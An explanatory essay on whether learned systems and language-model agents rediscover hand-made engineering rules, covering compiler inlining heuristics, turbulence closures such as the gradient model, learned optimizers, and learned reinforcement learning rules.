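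In one version the model could combine only 38 features that engineers had defined for the neural network. After a day and a half, its best rule made the test program 4.27% smaller than LLVM's hand-coded rule did. In another version the model could examine the code around each call without restriction, and the reduction reached 5.23%. The restricted search improved faster at first but levelled off sooner. This suggests that the engineers' features sped up the search early on but limited what it could find.

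Across more than ten other programs, the evolved rule reduced size by 8.79% on average and Google's neural network by 8.52%. The two may still make different decisions, but we can read how the evolved rule makes its own. It inlines any function with fewer than 10 instructions. It also inlines functions of up to 150 instructions that have only one use, and small enough functions that never write to memory. For the rest, it adds up points for the instructions, three for each call or branch and one or two for most others, and inlines the function if the total is below a threshold.

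Suppose the compiler is minimising size and considers a function of 12 instructions that writes to memory, with one input, several uses and a weighted count of 20. The threshold starts at 25, drops by 20 because the compiler is minimising size, and rises by 7 because the input has the expected type. The resulting threshold of 12 is below the weighted count, so the rule does not inline the function. If the input is also a constant, the threshold rises by another 10 to 22, and the rule inlines the function.

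The design closely resembles LLVM's. Both rules compare a cost with a threshold, and both favour constant inputs, calls that run often, and functions with simple control flow. A comment in the generated code labels the bonus for constant inputs a "Crazy Idea Enhancement", although LLVM's engineers had long taken constant inputs into account. The comments can also mislead in other ways. LLVM already requires inputs to have the expected type, so the 7-point bonus in effect applies to every input.

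The evolved rule is also much simpler, with 143 lines of code against LLVM's 2,115, though LLVM's version serves more purposes. The evolved rule counts instructions, whereas LLVM simulates the simplifications that inlining would allow. Chen and colleagues single out the new rule's readiness to inline functions with one use, since the compiler can then delete the original. This preference follows almost directly from the reward, because deleting the original counts towards the reduction in size. It isn't entirely new either, as LLVM already gave a large bonus to inlining the only call to a function private to its file.

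A rule for speed was harder to evolve. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best rule left programs 2.4% slower than LLVM's did, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro could not beat LLVM either when it started from scratch. When it started from the older model's best rule, it produced one that made programs 0.61% faster than LLVM's did. That rule contains a bonus for vector instructions, as LLVM's does, and multiplies the threshold by 10 for calls that run often. But its code includes a comment, apparently an instruction to the model, to use data on how often code runs. The model may have chosen the factor of 10 itself, but it did not have to discover that this data was useful.

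These resemblances may also come from the model's memory of its training data, since LLVM's source code and decades of writing about inlining are public. Starting from a rule that never inlines removes the old rule from the file, but the model may still remember it. Other systems supply such knowledge on purpose. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, a survey from November 2026, describes AwareCompiler, which gives its model structured knowledge about compilers to help it choose sequences of optimisation steps.

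The model departed more clearly from the engineers' approach in register allocation, where the compiler decides which values to keep in the processor's few registers. LLVM uses an elaborate hand-written formula to decide which values to handle first. Chen and colleagues had the model evolve a replacement, and the resulting rule gives every value the same priority, leaving them in the order they arrive. On the workload tested, programs came within 0.15% of their performance with the hand-written formula.

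Chen and colleagues leave open whether their system could find good rules without existing literature and examples to draw on. They suggest trying it on compilers for newer kinds of chips, where a language model has less to recall.

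## Turbulence: the gradient model and its instability

Engineers who simulate turbulence derived one of their formulas mathematically, whereas compiler engineers found most of their rules through intuition and measurement. Researchers can therefore compare a learned formula with the derived one term by term, including the coefficients. The derived formula predicts stored data almost perfectly, but simulations that use it tend to break down.

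Turbulent flows contain eddies of many sizes. A direct numerical simulation computes all of them, which takes too much computing power for most flows of practical interest. A large-eddy simulation computes only the larger eddies, on a coarse grid, and estimates the effect of the smaller ones with a formula called a closure. Climate models use closures for the same reason.

### What a coarse grid leaves out

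A moving fluid carries its own momentum, so the equations of motion contain products of velocities. A coarse simulation stores only averaged velocities, and the average of a product is not the product of the averages. Suppose the velocity rises steadily from 2 to 4 metres per second across a region. Its average is 3, and the square of the average is 9. The average of the squared velocity is 9⅓. The missing ⅓ is the subgrid stress:

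τ = average of u² − (average of u)²

When the flow has several directions, each pair of velocity components has its own stress:

τ_ij = average of (u_i × u_j) − (average of u_i) × (average of u_j)

Researchers can calculate these stresses by averaging the output of a direct simulation over larger regions. They call this filtering, and the width of the region, Δ, the filter width. A box filter weights every point in the region equally, while a Gaussian filter gives nearby points more weight. This calculation is impossible in a coarse simulation, because the first average depends on eddies that the simulation does not contain. The closure therefore has to estimate the stresses from the averaged velocities alone.

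Researchers test a closure offline by comparing its stresses with those from a direct simulation, and online by running a coarse simulation that uses it.

### Two closures made by hand

In 1963 Joseph Smagorinsky proposed treating the small eddies as extra viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. If u now stands for the averaged velocity, his closure is

τ_ij = −2ν S_ij, with ν = (CΔ)² × √(2 × sum of all S_ij²)

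The strain rate S_ij measures how fast the flow stretches or shears the fluid, and C is a constant, often set near 0.17. The formula omits a part of the stress that acts like pressure, which the simulation can include in its pressure term.

Friction always takes energy out of the resolved flow, which keeps simulations stable. But real small eddies sometimes pass energy back to larger ones, a process called backscatter that Smagorinsky's closure cannot reproduce. The stresses it predicts also look little like the true ones. *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data* (Jakhar, Guan and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation below 0.5 between predicted and true stresses for closures of this kind, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly.

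The gradient model, which dates from the 1970s, approximates the stress itself:

τ_ij = (Δ²/12) × sum over k of (∂u_i/∂x_k)(∂u_j/∂x_k)

It comes from a Taylor series, which describes a curve near a point by its slope, its curvature and so on. In one dimension, averaging any smooth quantity q over a width Δ gives

average of q = q + (Δ²/24) q″ + much smaller terms

where q″ is the second derivative. The slope makes no contribution because it cancels between the two sides of the point. Applying this rule to u² gives

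average of u² = u² + (Δ²/12)(u′² + u u″)

Applying it to u and squaring the result gives

(average of u)² = u² + (Δ²/12) u u″

The difference between the two is (Δ²/12) u′². Engineers then replace the slope of the true velocity with the slope of the averaged velocity, which changes only the smaller terms.

In the earlier example, the velocity changes by 2 across the region, so the formula gives 2²/12 = ⅓, which is correct. The formula is exact whenever the velocity follows a straight line. It is less accurate when an eddy fits inside the region, because the velocity can then rise and fall while the average has little slope.

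For moderate filter widths, the gradient model's correlation with the true stresses exceeds 0.9. But in the 1990s, engineers working mainly with three-dimensional flows found that simulations using the model become unstable. They tried several repairs, including removing the backscatter from the formula and adding an eddy viscosity. Many went back to eddy viscosity alone.

### Networks that learned from velocity gradients

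In *Searching for turbulence models by artificial neural network*, Gamahara and Hattori (2016) trained small networks on a direct simulation of flow through a channel. Each had one hidden layer of 100 units and predicted one of the six stress components at a point from the averaged flow at the same point. The researchers chose the inputs but not the form of the formula.

The networks first received the strain rates, which Smagorinsky's formula uses, and the distance from the wall. The correlation between their predictions and the true stress exceeded 0.7 for only one of the six components, and for another it was 0.15. When all nine velocity gradients replaced the strain rates, the correlation exceeded 0.7 for every component. Part of the improvement came from extra information, because strain rates leave out how the fluid rotates. Part must also have come from the form of the inputs, because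 separate strain and rotation rates, which together contain the same information as the nine gradients, gave worse results.

Gamahara and Hattori then removed gradients one at a time to see which ones the networks needed. They inferred that each stress depends on the gradients of the two velocity components it involves, as in the gradient model. The networks did not need gradients in the direction of the wall. This may be because the filter was narrowest in that direction, and the gradient model multiplies each term by the square of the filter width.

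Their direct comparison of outputs is less convincing. The networks' predictions correlated with the gradient model's at 0.63 to 0.76, and for every component this was lower than either one's correlation with the true stress. Some agreement arises simply because both track the truth, as with AlphaZero and Stockfish. If the errors of the networks and the gradient model were unrelated, the correlation between the two would be roughly the product of their correlations with the truth. For the stress along the channel, that product is 0.86 × 0.85 = 0.73, and the measured correlation was 0.65. The measured correlation was above the product for four components and below it for two. The networks had learned something close to the gradient model, but much of the agreement in outputs arises because both were fairly accurate.

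The training also succeeded only with narrow filters. Gamahara and Hattori point out that for such filters the true stress is close to the gradient model's prediction, so a network that learns the stress will resemble the gradient model however it computes its output.

Miyazaki and Hattori (2020), in *Improving accuracy of turbulence models by neural network*, studied turbulence away from walls and gave similar networks the second derivatives of velocity as well. This raised the correlation for one stress component from 0.81 to 0.95 with a Gaussian filter, but only from 0.75 to 0.78 with a box filter. The Taylor series explains the difference, because its next term consists of products of second derivatives for a Gaussian filter but does not have this simple form for a three-dimensional box filter. The extra inputs therefore helped the network most with the Gaussian filter, where they would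 also have helped an engineer.

Miyazaki and Hattori describe the learned closures as close but not identical to the gradient model. Their simulations with the network still agreed reasonably well with direct simulation. However, the network broke the symmetry of a test flow that should have stayed symmetrical, because nothing in its design enforced symmetry.

### An equation search that returned the gradient model

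The closest matches to the gradient model come from sparse regression, which picks a short formula from a long list of candidate terms and is not a neural network. Zanna and Bolton (2020) applied it to simulations of ocean eddies and found a formula that resembled the gradient model. The formula did well offline but made the ocean simulation unstable unless they weakened the stresses it predicted.

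Jakhar and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale to find out why. They simulated six flows in two dimensions. Three were turbulence driven by a steady force, and three were convection, in which a fluid moves because it is warmer at the bottom than at the top. For the stresses they listed 546 candidate terms, built from velocity derivatives up to the eighth order and products of them. The search then worked as follows:

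1. It gave every term a weight, choosing the weights that minimised the squared error in the stress.
2. It deleted terms whose weights were too uncertain, fitted the rest again, and repeated this until no uncertain terms remained.
3. The researchers varied the threshold for deletion, which produced formulas of different lengths, and plotted the correlation of each with the true stress. They chose the formula at the bend in the curve, beyond which more terms brought little improvement.

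In the driven turbulence, the search returned the gradient model for all three flows. With a Gaussian filter, theory gives a coefficient of Δ²/12, and the search found about Δ²/11.7 in the first flow. With a Gaussian filter followed by a box filter, theory gives Δ²/6, and the search found Δ²/5.7. The correlation between the predicted and true stress was about 0.99. The search found the same kind of formula for convection, but it was somewhat less accurate. The search used 100 snapshots of each flow, but a single snapshot gave nearly the same answer.

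Jakhar and colleagues also tried much shorter lists, including one made up of the ingredients of standard closures. The search could have picked an eddy-viscosity term but never did.

The regression could not have recalled the gradient model, because it was not trained on any text. The researchers did supply the candidate terms, though, so the search only had to select and weight them. Changing the filter gives better evidence that the search found the model because of the Taylor series behind it. With a filter that cuts off sharply at a certain eddy size, that series does not exist. The search then failed to find any consistent formula, and its correlations stayed below 0.4.

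The first term of the Taylor series makes up nearly all of the stress in these data. Any search for a short formula that minimises the squared error in the stress should therefore find it, provided the list contains the right terms. The derivation holds for the filtered product of any two smooth quantities, so it does not depend on the physics of fluids. The regression used the same inputs and target as the engineers of the 1970s and produced the same formula.

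The formula also had the same instability. Every simulation Jakhar and colleagues ran with it blew up, in all six flows and at every resolution they tried.

### Why no energy passes in two dimensions

In two-dimensional turbulence, a short calculation shows what the gradient model leaves out. Take one point in the flow and write its four velocity gradients as a matrix A. The symmetric part of A is the strain rate S:

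```
A = | a    b |        S = |    a      (b+c)/2 |
    | c   -a |            | (b+c)/2      -a   |
```

Here a and b are the gradients of the first velocity component in the first and second directions, and c is the gradient of the second component in the first direction. The last entry is −a because water, like air at low speed, hardly compresses, so if it stretches in one direction, it has to shrink equally fast in the other. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, is therefore zero.

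The gradient model sets the stress to Δ²/12 times A multiplied by its own transpose, Aᵀ, which is A with rows and columns exchanged:

```
A Aᵀ = | a² + b²    a(c-b)  |
       | a(c-b)     a² + c² |
```

The rate at which energy passes from the resolved flow to the unresolved eddies is

P = −trace(τS)

which means multiplying each entry of τ by the matching entry of S, adding up the results, and reversing the sign. For the gradient model, the sum is proportional to

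trace(AAᵀS) = a(a² + b²) + a(c − b)(c + b) − a(a² + c²)

= a³ + ab² + ac² − ab² − a³ − ac² = 0

The three parts sum to zero for any values of a, b and c. With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, for example, they are 5, 5 and −10. The gradient model therefore never moves energy between resolved and unresolved scales, at any point or time. For the same values, Smagorinsky's closure gives P = 29ν. Its P is never negative, because it is 2ν times a sum of squares.

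In a real two-dimensional flow, energy passes out of the resolved flow at some points and back into it at others. The gradient model misses all of this transfer, even though its stress has a correlation of 0.99 with the real stress. This is possible because the transfer depends on how the stress lines up with the strain, and large contributions to it cancel. The gradient model contributes exactly zero, so all of the real transfer comes from the small part of the stress that the model gets wrong. Comparing the stresses one component at a time gives this part almost no weight.

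Jakhar and colleagues think the missing transfer is the likely reason for the instability in two-dimensional turbulence. It can't be the reason everywhere, because their convection simulations also blew up. They filtered those only horizontally, so the terms no longer cancel, and the formula predicted the transfer of kinetic energy fairly well. But it poorly predicted the potential energy that small eddies return to larger ones, with a correlation as low as 0.15 in one case. In three dimensions, earlier researchers suspected that the gradient model removes too little energy or returns too much.

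### Choosing the formula by energy transfer as well

Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025), in *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, repeated the search on four two-dimensional flows. They extended the list to 930 terms, some of which let the stress depend on the recent history of the flow. They still fitted the weights by minimising the squared error in the stress, but changed the last step, the choice between formulas of different lengths. A formula now also had to predict the energy transfer well, both out of the resolved flow and back into it.

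By the old criterion, the bend in the curve was still at the gradient model, even with the longer list. By the new one, it moved to a formula with a second part:

τ_ij = gradient model + (Δ⁴/288) × sum over k and l of (∂²u_i/∂x_k∂x_l)(∂²u_j/∂x_k∂x_l)

This is the next term of the same Taylor series. None of the terms for the flow's history appeared, and neither did an eddy viscosity.

| Closure, in two dimensions | Correlation with true stress | Energy transfer | Online simulation |
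|---|---|---|---|
| Smagorinsky | Below 0.5 | Too much, in one direction only | Stable, but misses extremes |
| Gradient model | Above 0.9 | None | Unstable at every resolution |
| Gradient model with the next term | About 0.99 | About 62% of the true amount | Stable if the grid is fine enough |
| Gradient model with the next two terms | About 0.99 | About 78% of the true amount | Much the same as with one extra term |

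The grid is fine enough when it captures over 80% of the enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid spins. When stable, the simulations also reproduced the rare, intense vortices that stand in for extreme weather in these simple flows. Simulations with eddy viscosity smoothed too many of them away.

A different measure of success removed the shared instability on the finer grids. The longer list can't explain this, because the search still stopped at the gradient model when the researchers used that list with the old measure. Jakhar and colleagues needed to know what the gradient model was missing, but they didn't need a new method or a new kind of data. Their new criterion came directly from the finding, two years earlier, that the gradient model transfers no energy. Without that finding, a researcher would have had little reason to score a formula on energy transfer.

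Miyazaki and Hattori set out the same extended formula five years before Jakhar and colleagues did, credited it to previous work and ran simulations with it. Jakhar and colleagues nevertheless write that nobody had pursued the higher terms before. Their study did contribute a reason for preferring the formula and evidence of when it is stable in two dimensions.

There may also be other ways to remove the flaw. In 2022 Guan and colleagues trained a deep convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, on two-dimensional turbulence. They used essentially the same squared error in the stress that had led the regression to the gradient model, but the network did not have to choose from a fixed list of terms or keep its formula short. Jakhar and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that this network had a correlation above 0.95 and that simulations with it were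 stable and accurate. The flaw seems to come from combining the squared-error score with the demand for a short formula, so relaxing either one could help.

### Networks that pass offline and fail online

Putting energy into the score doesn't guarantee a stable simulation. Wu and Lele (2025), in *Addressing A Posteriori Performance Degradation in Neural Network Subgrid Stress Models*, trained networks for three-dimensional turbulence with the loss

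loss = relative error in the stress + relative error in the energy transfer

One of the learned models, trained on box-filtered data, still let energy build up in the smallest resolved eddies when it was used in a simulation.

Wu and Lele attribute such failures to distribution shift. In training, a network receives velocities averaged with a known filter. In a coarse simulation, the grid and the numerical method together act as a filter whose exact form is unknown. Different filters also give different stresses for the same flow, as the doubled coefficient in the equation search showed, so there is no single true stress for the network to learn. A closure's errors also alter the flow it receives as input at the next step, a second source of shift that Wu and Lele did not address.

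One remedy they tried was to train the network on data from two filters instead of one. The other was to leave out inputs that contain squares and cubes of the velocity gradients, which are more sensitive to differences between numerical methods. They measured the online error by comparing the energy at each eddy size in the simulation with that in the filtered direct simulation.

| Network | Offline error in the stress | Online error in the energy |
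|---|---|---|
| One filter, complex inputs | 0.75 | 18.9 |
| Two filters, complex inputs | 0.77 | 4.0 |
| One filter, simple inputs | 0.75 | 4.3 |
| Two filters, simple inputs | 0.76 | 3.7 |

The network that failed was as good offline as any of the others, so an engineer choosing between them on stored data would have had no reason to avoid it. Similarly, a reward model can score well on stored comparisons and fail once a language model is optimised against it. A small change to the first network's architecture, adding layers that rescale the activations, also reduced its online error to 5.6 without noticeably improving its offline error. Smagorinsky's closure had the opposite problem. It drained too much energy, which gave it an online error of 16.6.

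The failed network and the gradient model both did well offline and then removed too little energy from the smallest resolved eddies. Although the symptoms are similar, nobody has shown that the network had learned the gradient model. It was one of Wu and Lele's networks, which combined eight kinds of terms with weights that varied from point to point.

### Closures proposed by a language model

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-aware AI agents for autonomous turbulence model discovery via differentiable CFD*, built a system in which copies of GPT-5-mini suggest a formula for the closure, write the code for it, and read the results before suggesting another. The system can also adjust the numbers in a formula by gradient descent through the running simulation, so the formula is scored in an online test.

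In one task, the agents had to find a closure for two-dimensional turbulence on a 64-by-64 grid. The score was the error in the energy at each eddy size, compared with a simulation on a 512-by-512 grid. Without a closure, the error was 9.5. In a run restricted to explicit formulas, the agents settled on Smagorinsky's closure, with an error of 0.66. In an unrestricted run, they settled on a modified version of Cecil Leith's closure, in which the viscosity depends on how sharply the fluid's spin varies from place to place. Its error was 0.71, and the difference between the two errors is smaller than the random variation between simulations.

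The agents could not have chosen the gradient model, because Liu and colleagues required every closure in this task to be an eddy viscosity, so the match with Smagorinsky is less surprising than it looks. The requirement also gave the closures some of the flaws of eddy viscosity. A third run, restricted to neural networks, produced a network whose viscosity could never be negative, so it could only remove energy. Its viscosity averaged twice that of the Smagorinsky closure, and it appears to have removed slightly too much energy.

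The agents much more likely recalled the form of the closures than rediscovered it. Smagorinsky's formula is in every textbook on the subject, and the agents' first proposals were mostly classical closures, which they then modified. Liu and colleagues found no recent or specialised closures among these starting points, and note that this fits a model drawing on what its training data covered most heavily. In response to results, the agents later modified Leith's closure with a filter and a constant added to the viscosity. These changes look more like the agents' own work, but they did not clearly improve on Smagorinsky's closure. The constant supplied most of the viscosity, and because neither it nor the filter adjusts to the grid, the modified closure did worse than Smagorinsky's when Liu and colleagues moved it to a coarser grid.

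Training set Smagorinsky's constant to 0.154, below the textbook value of 0.17 for three dimensions and above the 0.11 to 0.13 that other researchers had estimated for a similar two-dimensional flow. The agents therefore did not take the final coefficient from a textbook, but they could still have recalled the formula.

In another task, Liu and colleagues hid a known law from the agents and gave them only the energy it produced at each eddy size. The law combined a uniform drag with hyperviscosity, a kind of friction that acts mainly on the smallest eddies. The agents found the right form and came within about 10% of both coefficients. This combination is also standard in simulations of two-dimensional turbulence, so the agents may have remembered it. In the run's last experiment, they added a Smagorinsky term that was not in the hidden law. The error fell from 0.76 to 0.34, but the hyperviscosity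 coefficient moved away from its true value.

A neural network in the same task is a better candidate for rediscovery. An agent designed it, but its 26,000 weights learned from the simulation how strongly to damp eddies of each size. The result roughly matched the shape of the hidden law, with nearly constant damping for large eddies and a steep increase for small ones. Unlike the hidden law, the network also damped eddies less at the size where the external force drives the flow.

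## Optimizers: momentum, clipping and step-size schedules

Engineers also wrote by hand the rules that train neural networks. An optimizer is the rule that turns each weight's gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight moves, into a change in the weight. The simplest is plain gradient descent:

new weight = weight − α × gradient

where α is the step size, or learning rate.

The ideal step also depends on how the loss curves in every direction. For a network with a million weights, a full table of curvatures has a trillion entries, so optimizers rely on cheaper rules. One of the oldest is momentum, which keeps a fading total of past gradients, the velocity:

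velocity = β × previous velocity + gradient

new weight = weight − α × velocity

The constant β, often 0.9, sets how slowly old gradients fade. With β = 0.9 and α = 0.1, three steps might go as follows:

| Step | Gradient | Velocity | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9 | −0.19 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.9 × 1.9 − 1 = 0.71 | −0.071 |

At the third step the gradient changes sign, so plain gradient descent would move the weight back up by 0.1. With momentum the weight keeps falling, because the two earlier gradients outweigh the new one. Momentum speeds up steady movement and damps back-and-forth movement.

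Gradient clipping caps large gradients, so one extreme batch of examples can't move the weights too far. A step-size schedule changes α during training, often with a short rise followed by a long decline. Other rules give each weight its own step size. RMSProp, for example, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, and Adam combines this with momentum.

### A recurrent network as the optimizer

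In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues replaced these formulas with a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers, called its state, from one step to the next. The network handled each weight separately, receiving only that weight's current gradient and returning a change to the weight.

To train it, the team let it run an optimization for 200 steps, calculated the average loss over the run, and used gradient descent to adjust the network so that this average would fall. They did this 5,000 times for each of four tasks, which gave them four learned optimizers:

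- linear regression, where the loss is a smooth bowl
- the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a curved valley and only two numbers to adjust
- a small network that separates two crescents of points
- an image network with 82,250 weights that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, the only task with noisy gradients

On every task, the learned optimizer reached a lower average loss than momentum, RMSProp or Adam, even though each of those used the best of 2,500 settings.

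This experiment is a cleaner test of rediscovery than the compiler studies, where the engineers' features already contained part of the answer. The team trained the recurrent network with Adam, clipping and a decreasing step size, but the network received nothing from those rules as an input or a target.

### What the state revealed

When the gradient is zero, the state eventually stops moving, at what mathematicians call a fixed point. Close to that point, the network behaves almost like a linear formula, which splits into separate directions, or eigenmodes. Along each one, the state follows

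v = β × previous v + α × gradient + a constant

This is the momentum formula. Each eigenmode's eigenvalue β sets how long the mode retains past gradients, and α sets how strongly a new gradient affects it.

The formula alone is weak evidence, because any smooth recurrent network takes this form near a fixed point. The mathematics does not guarantee that the state will stay near such a point, or that one eigenmode will matter far more than the rest, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues found both on the Rosenbrock task. Moving the state along the dominant eigenmode added the same amount to the weight change whatever the gradient was, as velocity does in momentum. The optimizers for linear regression and the crescents relied on one or two eigenmodes. The one for MNIST spread momentum over several, each with its own β, as in the hand-designed optimizer that Lucas and colleagues had already proposed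 in 2018.

One learned optimizer for linear regression also matched momentum numerically. Its dominant eigenmode had the same β and α as the best hand-tuned momentum, values that can also be derived algebraically. Running that eigenmode alone reproduced the full network's behaviour almost exactly. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the eigenmode is enough to produce the output. With further training, the optimizer began to outperform momentum, so the engineers' rule was an intermediate stage in what it learned.

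To look for clipping, the team held the state still, varied the gradient and plotted how much the weight changed. Plain gradient descent gives a straight line. The learned optimizers' curves were straight in the middle and, on most tasks, flattened for large gradients, which limits the step as clipping does. Some flattening was inevitable, since this kind of recurrent network is built from functions that level off, so the point where it began is more informative. In linear regression nearly all gradients fell on the straight part, while in the Rosenbrock task, where the loss rises steeply outside the valley, more of them reached the flat part. On MNIST the curve bent back, so that very large gradients produced smaller steps than moderate ones. The bend appeared in repeated training runs, and the team could not say what purpose it serves.

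Schedules appeared on only two tasks, linear regression and MNIST. The network had no step counter, but its state drifted along a fixed path even when the gradient was zero. The drift changed the effective step size, which is the slope of the update as a function of the gradient, without itself changing the weights. On both tasks the step size rose and then fell, like the schedules people write.

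The team considered one mechanism new, in which the optimizer adapts its step size to the gradients. RMSProp does this by keeping an average of squared gradients and dividing the step size by its square root. In the learned optimizers for the first three tasks, each constant gradient had its own fixed point, and these points lay along an S-shaped curve. A run of large gradients pulled the state towards one end of the curve, where the effective step size was smaller. This method differs from RMSProp's but has a similar effect, and the MNIST optimizer used a third method. The smallest learned step sizes were close to the best fixed step size for momentum. The team suggests that a fixed step size has to be small enough for the worst gradient, whereas the learned optimizers could take larger steps the rest of the time.

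These differences between tasks favour the explanation that engineers and networks both find good rules for the problem. The network clipped more where large gradients were common, and its momentum matched the best value where that value can be derived algebraically. However, the team analysed only the best optimizer for each task, and the tasks were small.

### Short-horizon bias

The average loss over 200 steps is an odd score, because real training runs are often hundreds of times longer. It also favours early progress within those 200 steps. On linear regression, the learned optimizer had a lower average because its losses were lower at the start, while hand-tuned momentum was still reducing the loss late in the run.

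*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) showed that choosing a step-size schedule by its results over short runs leads to cutting the step size much too early. The loss of a typical network is like a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. Noise in the gradients bounces the weights between the walls. Smaller steps reduce the bouncing, which lowers the loss almost at once, but they also slow progress along the floor, where most of the long-run gain lies.

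Suppose there are only two directions, and the loss in each is half the curvature times the squared distance from the best value. The steep direction has curvature 1, and noise with variance 1 keeps the weight fluctuating. The gentle direction has curvature 0.01 and no noise, and the weight starts 20 units from its best value. The step size is 1 until the optimizer cuts it to 0.1.

| When the optimizer cuts the step size | Average loss after 10 steps | Average loss after 1,000 steps |
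|---|---|---|
| At once | 2.04 | 0.30 |
| After 900 steps | 2.14 | 0.03 |

Cutting the step size immediately gives a better score after 10 steps but ends with about ten times the loss. Each step then covers only 0.1% of the remaining distance along the valley floor, compared with 1% at the larger step size.

Wu and colleagues worked through the same problem with 1,000 directions. After 250 steps, the loss was 63.86 with a schedule that minimised the loss one step ahead and 4.25 with one chosen for the whole run. Without noise, the two schedules were the same. Wu and colleagues also proved that looking one step ahead is optimal, at least without momentum, if all directions have equal curvature and noise. The bias therefore requires both noise and uneven curvature, which most network training has.

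The team then fitted schedules to a small network on MNIST. The schedule fitted to 100-step runs lowered the step size far faster than the one fitted to 20,000-step runs, and after 20,000 steps its training loss was more than a thousand times higher. Removing the noise from the trial runs did not help, because the fitted step sizes then became so large that training was unstable.

### Longer runs and borrowed schedules

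Training the optimizer on longer runs could fix this, but each run takes a lot of compute. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) describes a method that needs less compute, which Vicol and colleagues introduced in 2021. It divides a run into segments of, say, 50 steps and updates the learned optimizer after each segment without restarting the run. To estimate which updates help, it makes small random changes to the optimizer and measures the loss. It adds up the random changes across segments, so the estimate includes the effect of early changes on much later losses.

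VeLO, a learned optimizer from 2022, was trained for 4,000 months of processor time on runs of up to 200,000 steps, but according to Moudgil and colleagues it still failed on models with more than 600 million weights. Their own optimizer learns only the direction of each update, and people set the step size and schedule. An earlier version that also learned the schedule had failed on large tasks. The new version was trained for 4.5 hours on tiny image tasks, in runs of at most 2,000 steps, and then worked in a run of 50,000 steps and on a language model with 1.3 billion weights. It beat a tuned AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and practically tied with Muon, a newer hand-made optimizer.

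The learned part of this optimizer does not count as rediscovering momentum, because its inputs already include three running averages of the gradient, with β at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. They also include a running average of the squared gradient.

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, argue that training learned optimizers still favours short runs, because each practice run starts from random weights and training concentrates on the early steps. They save the state at the lowest loss of each run and start many later runs from there. This made training unstable, so they had the learned optimizer imitate AdamW or Muon and then phased the imitation out. Their best version beat both on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon stayed ahead at 1.3 billion. People still supplied the schedule, and, as with Google's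 inliner, any resemblance to the hand-made rule may come from the imitation.

### Do engineers tuning on short runs make the same error?

Wu and colleagues compared fixed step sizes on their 1,000-direction problem by the loss after a given number of steps, and small ones looked best. When they added 50 steps of declining step size to the end of each trial, larger ones looked best. The bias toward small step sizes comes from the scoring rather than the learner, so an engineer who compares short trials at a fixed step size would be misled in the same way and could use the same correction.

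Maheswaranathan and colleagues tuned momentum, RMSProp and Adam this way, with the same short-run score they used to train the networks. On MNIST, where gradients are noisy, this exposed both the hand-made and the learned optimizers to the bias, though nobody tested either for it. The linear regression task had no noise, so the matching momentum values there probably do not reflect a shared flaw. These results do not show how often engineers make this error in practice. In experiments by Wu's team, step sizes tuned by hand did far better than those chosen over a short horizon.

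### Reinforcement learning rules found by machine

Reinforcement learning also needs rules for turning rewards into a training signal. Most hand-designed rules use a value function, which predicts the total future reward from a given situation. They often train this function by bootstrapping, which adjusts the prediction for one situation towards the reward just received plus the prediction for the next, instead of waiting for the final result.

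*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a network could discover value functions and bootstrapping itself. The agents produced 30 extra numbers with no assigned meaning, and a second network, the learned rule, set targets for those numbers and for the agents' choices. After training on small grid worlds and similar toy problems, the numbers were large near rewards and spread to neighbouring squares, as values do. A simple model could recover the true values from them almost as accurately as from a standard hand-designed method. The rule had rediscovered something close to a value function, along with a form of bootstrapping. Bootstrapping was easier to find because the rule's inputs included the agent's predictions for both the current situation and the next.

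*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the web page for a paper in *Nature*, describes a much larger search. Many agents played different games while a shared network defined their loss, and the team adjusted that network to make the agents learn better. The final rule, Disco103, came from 103 environments and matched or beat leading hand-designed rules on several benchmarks, including games not used in the search.

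Engineers supplied many of the familiar devices in Disco103. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, lists an ordinary value function, a slowly changing copy of the agent's weights that steadies the targets, and running averages. Asystemoffields, describing a public copy of the rule in *disco-103*, also lists advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than expected. Bootstrapping of the unlabelled predictions is a better candidate for rediscovery, and Luo credits the original team with explaining it in an earlier version. Those predictions also seem to go beyond standard value functions, because they anticipate large rewards and how undecided the agent will be later.

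Unlike standard rules, the rule also has a memory that lasts throughout an agent's training. Luo tested what the memory contributes by holding it at zero. In Catch, a simple game, agents with the memory active learned well when rewards were multiplied by anything from 0.001 to 1,000, but with the memory held at zero they needed a multiplier of at least 1. PopArt, a hand-made method for rescaling values, helped a standard agent with very large rewards but not with very small ones, so the learned memory does a related job but doesn't replicate PopArt. In Breakout, a more complex game, holding the memory at zero did not narrow the range of reward scales that worked.

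After the controls in Catch were reversed, DQN, a well-known hand-made rule, recovered slightly better than Disco103 when Luo gave both the same amount of storage for old experience. Disco103 had seemed to recover faster when DQN was learning from a much larger store, most of it from before the change.

Language models can also generate new rules. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) used them to modify SAC, a hand-designed rule, and reports a median improvement of 39.8% over its own SAC baseline on 17 tasks. Any familiar techniques in the resulting rules could have come from SAC itself or from the models' training data.

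## Search engines: counting matching words

A search engine ranks documents by their relevance to a query. Relevance is a human judgement, so researchers can't calculate it as they can the stress that a turbulence model approximates. Instead, they have assessors read a query and a passage and grade the match, often from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (an exact answer). Assessors often disagree with one another.

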